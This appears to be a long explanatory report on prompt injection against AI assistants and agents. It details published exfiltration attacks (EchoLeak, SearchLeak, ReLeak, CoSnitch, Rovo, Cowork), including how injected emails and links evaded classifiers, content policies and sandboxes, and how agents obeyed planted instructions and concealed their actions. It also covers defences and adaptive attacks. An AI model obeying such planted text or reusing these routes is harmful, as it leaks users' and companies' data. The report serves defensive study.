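
The tool can instead use the permissions of whoever is using the application. A search for salaries then returns only records that this person could have opened anyway. A third choice is a credential limited to one task, such as reading a single support ticket and drafting a reply. The table shows what a successful injection could make the model read in each case:

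| Identity | Bob types the injection himself | An outsider plants it in something Alice's assistant reads |
|---|---|---|
| Service account with full access | Every record | Every record |
| The user's own permissions | Records Bob may already read | Every record Alice may read |
| Credential for one task | Records the task needs | Records the task needs |

Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, argues for enforcing permissions at the data, outside the model. He writes that an agent that inherits the user's permissions can't send out anything the user wasn't authorised to read. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, a data-security company, so he has an interest in this conclusion. He is right about Bob and the HR records, but inherited permissions protect Alice much less, because she may be authorised to read everything the outsider wants.

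A task credential protects Alice better if ordinary code or a person decides what the task requires before the model reads any untrusted text. That decision is easy when Alice wants a summary of one ticket, but harder when she asks whether any customer has reported the same problem, because the assistant then needs to read many customers' tickets.

### The confused deputy

This kind of failure is named after Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a billing accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run) that kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

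Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that file, even though the user did not.

Hardy traced the accident to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own and the user's, with no way to specify which one to use. Checking the file name wouldn't have been a good fix, because some users had legitimate reasons to write to files in that directory. He preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and also carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file couldn't get the compiler to write to it just by giving its name.

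An assistant that reads support tickets is in much the same position as the compiler. Its permissions come from the developer or the employee using it, but a customer wrote some of the text that determines its next query. The model is arguably easier to misuse, because the user at Tymshare could choose only where the compiler's output went, while an attacker can use an injected instruction to choose the whole action.

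A task credential works like a capability. If it covers only one ticket, an instruction in that ticket can't give the model access to any other record. This doesn't help when the task requires both the attacker's text and the confidential record, because the model then has permission to read both and may combine them.

### A ticket that opens another table

In mid-2025, a security team called General Analysis demonstrated the problem on Supabase, a database platform built on the open-source system PostgreSQL. Supabase publishes an MCP server that lets a model query a developer's database. The demonstration imagined a company with a support desk, where three parties had different access, as Pomerium, a security vendor, explains:

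- A customer used a public form and could only create their own tickets and messages.
- A human support agent could read and answer tickets but had no rights to sensitive tables.
- A developer's assistant, in the code editor Cursor, connected with a key called service_role, which let it run any query on any table.

The customer files a ticket that contains instructions for the assistant. Later, the developer asks the assistant to list the latest tickets. It queries the ticket table, and the instructions enter its context. According to the account that Willison (2025) quotes, the instructions are to read a private table of integration tokens (credentials for other services) and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The customer then opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

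The assistant's account is allowed to run every query in this sequence. If the assistant had used the support agent's role, it could still have listed the tickets, but the database would have rejected its query for the tokens. The developer would still have had everything needed for the task.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that no customer had reported such a leak. The company had tried wrapping query results in warnings not to follow instructions inside them, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Supabase's main advice is to connect agents to a development database or an anonymised copy, never to live data. It also recommends making the user approve each tool call, but warns that people tire of checking. For companies that run the model themselves, it suggests CaMeL, a design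 that separates untrusted data from the model that plans the actions.

Supabase also recommends a read-only mode, which runs queries as a database user that can't write. In the demonstration, this would have stopped the assistant from copying the tokens into the ticket. In Willison's view, it removes the attacker's way of receiving the data. But the assistant could still read the tokens, so a second tool that can send messages or make web requests could still be used to send them to the attacker.

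### What row-level security stops

A company can also put the restrictions in the database itself. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* describes row-level security, a set of rules that limit which rows of a table each database user can read or change. A policy on a customer table might return only the logged-in customer's row. If all customers share one database account, the application has to pass the current customer's identity to the database, and ordinary code should supply that identity rather than the model.

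Pedro and colleagues built a similar protection outside the database, with code that rewrites the model's queries. Suppose user 5 persuades the model to ask for everyone's email address. The code changes the query to:

SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias

The part in brackets runs first and selects only user 5's record, so the rest of the query can return only one address. Nothing the user types can make the code leave out this condition. Rewriting a query took 1.87 milliseconds on average. In the tests, this stopped users from reading other people's records, but it didn't stop instructions planted in the database from altering answers or changing records.

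Supabase says its MCP server does not bypass row-level security, while General Analysis says the assistant's role in the demonstration bypassed all of those protections. Both descriptions can be accurate, because PostgreSQL exempts some roles from row-level security policies. Superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS setting always bypass the policies, and a table's owner normally does too. In the demonstration, the database was enforcing its policies, but they did not apply to the service_role key.

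Views are an easily overlooked exemption from row-level security policies. A view is a saved query that other queries can use like a table, and Supabase's *Row Level Security* warns that views ignore the policies by default. A view of a protected table can therefore return every row the policies were meant to withhold.

Even without such gaps, row-level security only determines whether an account may read a row. If Alice may read an outsider's ticket and a confidential one, her assistant can retrieve both.

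### One agent recruiting another

AppOmni, a security company, demonstrated this on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests and other work. By default, ServiceNow's Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the person who starts the interaction. The Hacker News reported the finding in November 2025.

AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. He filed a ticket as this user and included an instruction to copy a confidential ticket's contents into the new ticket, with help from other agents if necessary. An administrator then had an agent process the new ticket.

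This agent was built to read and summarise tickets. ServiceNow's software looked for another agent that could carry out the rest of the instruction and found one that could read, create and update records. The second agent copied the confidential text into the user's own ticket. ServiceNow's access control lists had prevented the user from opening the confidential ticket directly, and its prompt-injection protection was on throughout.

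Both agents ran with the administrator's permissions, so the second one provided a tool for changing records but no wider permission to read them. Giving each agent only a few tools therefore offers little protection if an agent can call on others for tasks it can't do itself. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

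By default, ServiceNow puts agents published to the same channel on one team and makes them discoverable to each other. The company told Costello that this behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. AppOmni, which sells software for monitoring these agents, recommends separate teams for separate tasks and human approval for powerful tools.

Costello's test shows that delegation can carry an attack further, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. In the Enron mailbox test by Chang and colleagues, a group of agents ran the malicious script far more often than a single agent did, which suggests that the effect can be large.

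### Many searches from one instruction

A planted instruction can also make a single agent search repeatedly. If each search returns ten passages, an agent that searches 20 times can expose up to 200 passages to the attacker instead of ten. The agent can use each result to decide what to search for next, much as extraction programs such as Pirates do from outside the application.

The attacker may not need to know how the company organises its data, because the agent can look this up. In one of Pedro and colleagues' examples, the agent first listed the database's tables, as it would for an ordinary question. A planted job description then caused it to change another user's email address, query the database again and answer the original question without mentioning the change. The simpler chatbot couldn't do this because it was limited to one query.

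A longer chain also has more places to fail. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each step, and the steps are independent, it will complete three steps 73% of the time and ten steps 35% of the time. The attacker can reduce this problem by having the model send out what it finds after each search, if the application provides a way.

### How often the models comply

Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, tested a short chain of this kind on 28 models in October 2025. The agent could search an internal knowledge base and fetch web pages. A user asked it to summarise a blog post, which contained invisible instructions to look up a project's secret, put it into a web address and request that address from the attacker's server. Rall and colleagues wrote the instructions in 89 ways and made 12 versions of each, for a total of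 1,068 attacks per model. These are some of the results:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Mercury | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% |

Of the 28 models, 23 sent the secret less than 10% of the time, including six that never sent it. Rall and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knows the target model can "reliably" steal data when there are no adequate defences, which is true of Grok 4 but not of most of the others.

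The test made some things easy for the attacker. The agent always fetched the malicious page, so the rates don't account for the difficulty of getting a search engine to return it. There was also no filter checking the text. But the researchers tried each version only once, and an attacker could repeat or revise the ones that failed.

A score of zero is also hard to interpret, because some models may have ignored the instruction while others may have been unable to carry out all three steps. A model that scored zero might still be vulnerable to a different kind of text, such as the imitated reasoning that Ye and colleagues used against OpenAI's models.

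Rall and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and its vulnerability. Disguising the instructions generally made the attack less successful, probably because the model had more trouble following them. Unmodified instructions succeeded most often, with an average success rate of just over 12%.

Differences between models make it hard to identify a trend over time. Freestone reports that attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark succeeded against GPT-4 24% of the time in 2024, or 47% with stronger attacks. Several models in the 2025 test did far better, but Grok 4 did worse. Newer models aren't always safer. The newest of the three Gemini models in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* leaked data most often.

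The most recent comparison involves a different kind of permission, network access. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a test application called TicketOracle, whose model could make web requests from the application's own server. A company's server can often reach internal systems that an outsider's computer can't, so an injected instruction can use that access even if the database account is tightly restricted. Susceptibility varied substantially across the seven models they tested in five attack scenarios. They attribute the weakness mainly to the application around the model, and the likelihood of a successful attack largely to the model. A more resistant model would therefore make an attack less likely to work, but the company would still have to restrict which addresses the server can contact.

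## How the data leaves the application

Attacks on commercial assistants have mostly used web addresses to get the data out. When software requests a page or an image, it sends the address to the server that the address names, and servers usually log such requests. The attacker has the model write an address that starts with the name of his own server and ends with the stolen text. Once any software requests that address, he can read the text in his server's log, even if the server returns nothing.

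### Seven exit channels

| Exit channel | How the data travels | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The answer itself | The attacker reads the answer, or a message or record that the model writes | Nothing, or send a draft |
| A link | The user's browser requests the address | Click the link |
| An image | The browser requests the address while displaying the answer | Nothing more |
| A fetch by the provider | The provider's own servers request the address | Nothing more |
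| A generated file | Software that processes the file requests an address inside it | Nothing more |
| Code | A program that the model writes connects to the network | Nothing more |
| An upload to an approved service | The model sends the data to an account that the attacker holds there | Nothing more |

The first row covers Bob's questions to the HR model, the revenue figure hidden in a meeting date, and the tokens copied into a support ticket. Vendors can restrict the other six channels, but each restriction applies to only one piece of software. For example, a rule enforced by the user's browser doesn't affect requests from the provider's servers. Even with web search turned off, the model may still be able to open an address it already has.

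### One click or none

Security firms classify these attacks by what the victim has to do. In a one-click attack, the victim follows a link to the genuine assistant. The link contains a prompt, which the assistant runs as if the victim had typed it. In a zero-click attack, the attacker sends an email or plants a document, and the victim doesn't have to open it or click anything.

A zero-click attack usually still requires the victim to use the assistant, because something must cause the assistant to read the attacker's text. The Hacker News (2026) objects to using the term for an attack on Atlassian's assistant in which the victim uploads a poisoned file and then makes an ordinary request. The term fits better when the text arrives by email, since the victim never chooses to give it to the assistant.

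A one-click attack also bypasses any rule that a model should follow the user and ignore instructions in documents, because the attacker's prompt reaches the model as the user's own message. The application has to prevent this, for example by requiring the user to press Enter before it runs a prompt from a link.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mailboxes, Teams chats, OneDrive files and SharePoint sites. Although only employees can use it, anyone can add text to their mailboxes by emailing them. In January 2025, Aim Labs, then the research group of the start-up Aim Security, told Microsoft about an attack that exploited this. Goldman (2025) described it in *Fortune* that June as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent.

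Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how a single email got past four safeguards:

1. Microsoft's classifiers look for injected instructions. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifiers let it through.
2. Copilot removes external links and images from its answers. It recognised the usual notation for them but missed a less common one.
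3. A content security policy, a set of rules that a web page gives the browser, limited images to approved domains. Microsoft Teams was on the list, and one of its services would fetch any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.
4. Copilot normally cites its sources. The email told its reader never to refer to it, so the answer gave the employee no sign of where the instructions came from.

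The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had retrieved. In the email, the attacker asked for the most sensitive item in that context, so they didn't need to know what data the company had.

Copilot still had to retrieve the email, so Ravia's team wrote a long one that repeated the instructions under headings about different staff matters, such as onboarding and leave. If the system splits emails into chunks, each heading gives the email another chance of matching a question. Copilot retrieved the email when asked about various topics, although Ravia gives no success rate.

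The team also considered altering individual characters, which can change a text's embedding a lot while leaving the text readable to an LLM. With one OpenAI embedding model, a text and its altered copy had a cosine similarity as low as 0.7. The team couldn't tune such changes to Copilot because they didn't know which embedding model it used.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*. Ravia says that, as far as his team knows, customers' administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack.

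### SearchLeak

A year later, the security company Varonis got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through a different approved domain. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a one-click attack on Copilot's enterprise search, which accepts a search request as part of a web address. Copilot treated the request as instructions. Because the link led to a real Microsoft site, tools that block suspicious links did not stop the attack.

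Copilot then searched with the victim's permissions, which covered email, calendar entries and any files the victim could open. The demonstration extracted an email's subject line. That can be enough to break into another account, because some services put login codes there.

Microsoft's safeguard against dangerous output wrapped each Copilot answer once it was finished, so that the browser would show any image code as plain text. But the browser displays an answer while the model is still writing it, so it had requested the image before the safeguard ran.

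The content security policy blocked images from the attacker's server but allowed them from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing can analyse an image at an address the user supplies. Its servers requested the attacker's address and sent the stolen subject line with the request. The browser's policy didn't apply to that request because it came from Bing.

Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, and rated it critical. Taler argues that the attack needed every step, so blocking any one of them would have stopped this version. Bing was already on the list of approved domains that Ravia published in 2025, so closing the route through Teams would not have closed the one through Bing.

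### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team that discovered EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the team published three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the team used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts.

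The entry point was again an email, and the attacks could reach any email, document or financial record that the employee's permissions allowed. Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one worded as a routine business requirement, according to the Cato report quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Microsoft's injection classifiers did not prevent this. The three attacks used different exits:

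| Exit | What the safeguard missed | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| An image fetched through Bing | The browser's rules did not cover Bing's servers | 15 November |
| A generated file | Microsoft's background software requested an address inside the file | 11 November |
| Code written by the model | The sandbox's block on outgoing traffic had gaps | 17 September |

In the second attack, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing an address that included the stolen data. Microsoft's software then processed the saved file and requested the address. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that this could happen after the conversation had ended. An employee who closed the chat because something looked wrong might therefore not stop the leak.

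The third attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs model-written Python programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no outgoing network access. The researchers found ways around that restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. Rubrik Zero Labs describes a separate attack, ChatMate, in which a malicious document led Copilot to run code that escaped the sandbox and gave an attacker continuing control of the assistant.

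TechRadar reports that Teams fetched the image in the first attack, while Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico report that Bing did. TechRadar also suggests that Microsoft introduced its content security policy after EchoLeak, but Ravia's report shows that the policy was already in force and that the attack bypassed it.

Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, and the last fix came about three months after the last report. The researchers say Microsoft has made too little progress since EchoLeak. They also point out that Copilot can now take more kinds of action, which gives attackers more ways to send data out using the same weakness.

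### Copilot's consumer version

Two other one-click attacks by Varonis affected Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer product, which is separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes the first, which Varonis disclosed in January 2026. The attack got past Copilot's safeguards by making the same request twice. It threatened personal data but did not affect enterprise customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

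Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a link carrying a prompt that ran in Copilot as soon as the page loaded, even if the victim closed the tab immediately. Microsoft had tried to disable this behaviour, but an undocumented setting still allowed it. The researchers learned of the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt could not run by itself.

The prompt could make Copilot search the victim's Copilot history and any connected accounts, such as Gmail, Google Drive, a calendar or OneDrive. Copilot then sent the data out by putting it in a web address and opening that address, as it would to summarise a page for the user.

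Varonis encoded the data as base64, which represents any text using a limited set of characters. This helps the attacker because a filter that looks for words such as "password" won't find them in the encoded text. Base64 makes text about a third longer, although Varonis says it compresses the data. In Varonis's example, a message of 41 characters became 56.

Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fixes on 18 August 2026. United Nations University identifies CoSnitch as CVE-2026-24301 and distinguishes it from the separate flaws in the enterprise version. Employers could still be affected, because an employee might connect a work account to a personal assistant.

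A related flaw let a web page change what Copilot remembered about a user. If the user asked Copilot to summarize the page, hidden instructions in it could make Copilot save an entry to its permanent memory. That entry would affect every later conversation until the user deleted it, and changing a password would not remove it.

### The same exits at other vendors

Atlassian's Rovo assistant works across Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which holds a company's internal pages. It can also search connected services such as Slack and Microsoft 365. Two security firms found different ways to attack it.

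Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a one-click attack on Atlassian's Rovo. A link placed the attacker's prompt in Rovo's chat, and Rovo ran it with the victim's permissions and no warning. Varonis focuses on a research agent inside Rovo that could send out what it found because it can browse the web. According to The Hacker News, the public record of the flaw shows the data leaving in the address of an image. The researcher used this method to steal a private API key from a Confluence page. Atlassian fixed the flaw on 8 July 2026 and paid a $6,000 reward.

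PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack that placed the attacker's instructions in a file. The victim uploaded the file and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, appended what it found to the attacker's URL and opened it. When the victim returned to the chat, it showed the suggested ticket updates and no trace of the theft.

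The attack still worked when the company had turned off web search for Rovo. The setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but left it with the tool that opens search results. PromptArmor reported the attack to Atlassian on 23 May and published its findings on 5 August, saying that Rovo remained vulnerable. Three days later, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix.

Google's workplace assistant, Gemini Enterprise, had a flaw much like EchoLeak. In December 2025, Noma Security published GeminiJack, an attack in which a shared document, email or calendar invitation contained the attacker's instructions. An employee's ordinary search retrieved the instructions, and the data left in the address of an image. Google changed the product after Noma reported the flaw.

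Data can leave through an upload to an approved service. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with a user's files, runs code in an environment that can contact only certain domains, including Anthropic's own. In January 2026, researchers hid instructions in a file that made Cowork upload the user's documents to Anthropic using the attacker's account key. The network rules allowed the upload, and the documents arrived in the attacker's account.

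### What demonstrations show about real attacks

Each of these reports shows that a path existed when the researchers tested it, but none gives a success rate. A team that tries many prompts and publishes one that worked has shown that an attacker could do the same, but an employee's chance of losing data also depends on how often a malicious email reaches the model's context and how often the model follows it. Severity ratings describe the possible damage and the conditions for an attack, not its frequency.

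The firms that publish these reports also sell protection against such attacks. Ravia's account of EchoLeak, for example, ends by recommending Aim's own product. There is independent evidence that some of the flaws were real, since Microsoft fixed those in Copilot and Atlassian gave a reward for RovoBlast. Atlassian has not similarly confirmed PromptArmor's attack on Rovo, and The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently reproduced PromptArmor's finding about web search.

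There is little evidence that criminals used any of these paths. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected by EchoLeak. Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak, and Varonis had seen no sign of attacks using CoSnitch. Neither report on Rovo mentions a real victim, although The Hacker News points out that this does not prove there were none.

Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is probably the strongest of these, because Microsoft runs the servers that would have passed on the data, while a security firm usually sees only its own customers' systems. These thefts can also be hard to notice, because the request that carries the data may look like any other page request the assistant makes, and several of the attacks left nothing unusual in the conversation.

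Attackers also plant instructions for AI systems outside research demonstrations. Google and the security company Forcepoint both reported finding such instructions on public web pages in spring 2026. These pages are evidence of attempted attacks, but to prove theft, investigators would also need to show that an assistant read a page, followed the instructions and sent out data.

### What exit restrictions stopped and missed

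In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, a content security policy blocked the simplest attack, which was to have the browser load an injected image directly from the attacker's server. The researchers needed another flaw to get around the policy.

The policy was weak because it trusted so many services. The list that Ravia published has 29 different entries, and some cover every address under a domain. Any listed service that fetches addresses for other people can pass data to an unlisted server. Taler therefore recommends checking approved domains for such services. Such a check would have closed the routes through Teams and Bing, but a browser policy can't control background software or code running on the provider's servers.

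Domain allowlists also work poorly for services that many customers share, because a domain name identifies the company that runs the service but not the account that receives the data. An early version of EchoLeak used the attacker's SharePoint site, which the policy allowed because it was under Microsoft's domain. That version required the employee to accept an invitation to the site, so the researchers found another route through Teams. In the Cowork attack, the approved domain was Anthropic's, and the attacker only needed an account there.

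An allowlist could check the account as well as the domain. For instance, Cowork's environment could allow uploads to Anthropic only with the user's own key, which would stop that attack while keeping the service available.

Blocking all outgoing traffic is stricter and, in principle, also stops uploads to approved services. The failures in Copilot's sandbox came from gaps in the block, which Microsoft could fix. But the block applied only to the code interpreter, so even if it had worked perfectly, data could still have left through the image and the generated file. Rovo's web-search setting was similarly limited because it removed one tool but left another that could reach the network.

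Varonis concludes from SearchLeak that data can leak even if the assistant has no internet access of its own. In that attack, the assistant produced an answer, the browser displayed it, and Bing contacted the outside server. A company that checks only which tools the model can call would miss this route. The check also has to cover everything that later processes the model's output, such as the chat window, a link preview or a program that inspects saved files.

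These reports can't show how many attacks the restrictions prevented, because researchers publish successful attacks and rarely report blocked ones. The fact that every published attack got past a safeguard is therefore poor evidence that safeguards seldom work.

PromptArmor reports that Rovo did not block the model from opening an address it had put together itself. An application could prevent this by allowing only addresses that already appear in the user's message or in search results. The model could then still open ordinary web pages, but it could not add data from a Jira ticket to the end of an address and open it.

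This rule would greatly reduce the amount of data an attacker could take, but not to zero. If the attacker can supply the permitted addresses, the model's choice among them can reveal information. For example, choosing one of ten addresses can reveal one digit. To prevent this, the application would also have to control who supplies the addresses, or stop untrusted text from influencing which one the model opens.

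## Training models to tell instructions from data

A programmer who uses a parameterised query decides what the database will do before any user types anything. The query has a gap where the user's text will go:

SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = ?

The database parses this line first and fills in the name afterwards. If someone types SQL into the name box, the database searches for a user with that text as their name and finds no match.

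*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why separating instructions from data works for SQL but not for prompts. SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. For example, "Please send me the figures" has the same wording whether Alice types it as an instruction or Bob writes it in an email.

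In a December 2025 post for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent fix. He describes detection, training and marking as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. He still recommends some of these techniques because they make attacks harder, but he tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

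*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and claims to prove mathematically that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way. Even if the proof is correct, such a model could still fail very rarely, and the proof doesn't cover designs that enforce a separation. So it still matters how far training can reduce the failures and what the model loses as a result.

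### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure the problem. They treat a model g as having two inputs, an instruction s and some data d. They then add a short extra request x, called a probe, to one input or the other. The separation score is the average, over many combinations of s, d and x, of

D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

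where "+" joins two texts and D measures how much the model's possible outputs differ between the two cases. If a model simply joins its inputs, it receives the text s + x + d both times and scores 0. A model that carries out the probe only when it is part of the instruction produces very different outputs and scores highly.

Nobody can list every output a real model might produce, so Zverev and colleagues also devised a practical version. Their probes have one-word answers that would hardly ever appear otherwise. In one example, the instruction is to classify the sentiment of a text about a disappointing product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the output contains the word "murder", the model has answered the probe instead of treating it as text to classify. The practical score is

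separation = (probes answered as instructions but not as data) / (probes answered as instructions)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are in the instruction, and 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its separation score is 20/80, or 25%, because it doesn't answer 20 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its utility score, the share of all probes it answers when they are in the instruction, is 80%.

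Zverev and colleagues tested nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, with the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. Separation scores ranged from 13% to 73%. More capable models did not do better; GPT-4 scored 21% and GPT-3.5 scored 57%. Zverev and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to do two tasks at once and so ignore the probe, which means a high score can come from a lack of ability. Gemma-2B had the best separation but answered only 37% of the probes even when they were given as proper instructions.

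A well-chosen prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95%, but it still answered about 400 probes it should have ignored. This score may be inflated because GPT-4 helped write the test. Fine-tuning raised the seven open models' average score from 37.5% to 95.5%, but lowered their average utility from 67.8% to 50.0%. The models became less likely to carry out requests in general, including those they should have followed.

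The probes are harmless, undisguised questions, so a high score doesn't show that a model can resist an attacker. A low score does suggest that the model is vulnerable.

### Marking the untrusted text

Spotlighting, one of the defences in Microsoft's email contest, changes only the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes several versions. In delimiting, the application puts special symbols around a document and tells the model never to obey anything between them. In datamarking, it also inserts a symbol throughout the document, so that "lunch is at noon" might become "lunch^is^at^noon". An attacker could try to imitate the closing symbol to escape a delimited block. Datamarking makes this harder because the application marks everything the attacker writes.

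Google's researchers tested a version that inserted a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction. The model was less likely to respond to the instruction but could still summarise the email fairly well. Much of the benefit may come from garbling the attacker's text rather than from teaching the model to tell instructions from data. The researchers expected the defence to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

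### Training on structured inputs and preferences

StruQ, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the input format and the model's weights. Its front end puts the instruction and the data in separate sections, marked with reserved tokens, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples that pair planted instructions with answers that ignore them. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) points out that this requires a modified interface and a retrained model, which may be difficult for a company that rents a closed model through an API.

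*SecAlign* (2024) uses the same kind of format but trains the model on pairs of answers. In one example, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data describes a function that tests whether a number is prime. The training program adds an unrelated question to the data, asking whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is about dinosaurs. A program can assemble these examples from existing texts, so nobody has to write or rate them by hand. In about 10% of the examples, the added text also imitates the markers that separate parts of the input.

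The training method is direct preference optimisation. If y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, P the model's probability for an answer and P₀ its probability before this training, the method reduces

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)) − log(P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻)) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a fixed positive number. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the answer about dinosaurs becomes a thousand times less likely, the loss falls to 0.41. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards only the correct answer, while this loss also falls when the model becomes less likely to obey the planted question.

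According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), SecAlign reduced the success rate to nearly zero for both hand-written attacks and GCG, a standard program that uses a model's gradients to search for effective attack strings. The paper also presents attacks that use knowledge of a model's architecture to break such defences.

### Ranking the sources

Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of a model's input. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranking source. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) describes plain data as the lowest level of such a hierarchy.

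Ranking instructions by their source suits real applications better than simply dividing text into instructions and data, because the developer and the user can both give legitimate instructions and sometimes disagree. But the model has to recognise who wrote each passage before it can apply the ranking. Ye and colleagues found that when text that read like a user's message was marked as tool output, models still represented it mostly as the user's. A model with this fault could learn the ranking perfectly and still give an attacker's text the same priority as the user's.

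### Giving data a different representation

ASIDE tries to correct this fault in the model's first step, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Normally, the word "send" gets the same numbers in Alice's request as in Bob's email, and the model has to infer its role from the surrounding text. With ASIDE, ordinary code takes the numbers for each data token in pairs and turns every pair by 90 degrees:

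(a, b) → (−b, a)

Tokens in the instruction keep their original numbers. Bob can't undo the rotation by imitating a control token, because the code chooses which tokens to rotate based on the text's source. The application has to track the source of every passage, which is easy for a mail program but harder for a general chat assistant whose user pastes in a document with a request.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters with this change, using about 52,000 ordinary examples and no attacks. Their separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of models that had only delimiters and a warning, and utility changed little for most models. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The benefit varied widely between models. On the second set, the rate fell from 33.4%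 to 9.6% for Mistral 7B but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B.

The rotation seems to cause at least part of the improvement. When Zverev and colleagues used unrotated embeddings for the probe and changed nothing else, an ASIDE model followed the probe almost twice as often. They tested only single exchanges and existing sets of attacks, so an attack designed specifically for ASIDE might succeed much more often.

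### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Defences often look strong because their designers test them on attacks written earlier for other systems. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

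For agents, they used a search program. An LLM writes a malicious text, the program plants it in a tool's result and runs the agent, and another LLM scores how close the attack came to succeeding. The program keeps the most promising texts and asks for improved versions, up to a limit of 800 queries. These are some of its results on 80 attack scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks:

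| Model | Defence | Standard attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | Preference training | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 72% |
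| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard detector | 0% | 49% | 54% |

Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to resist prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues conclude that it gives essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. Successful attacks did take more queries, with a median of 37 compared with 14 for the original model. The developers' training also did not include tool calls, so it did not prepare the model for use in an agent.

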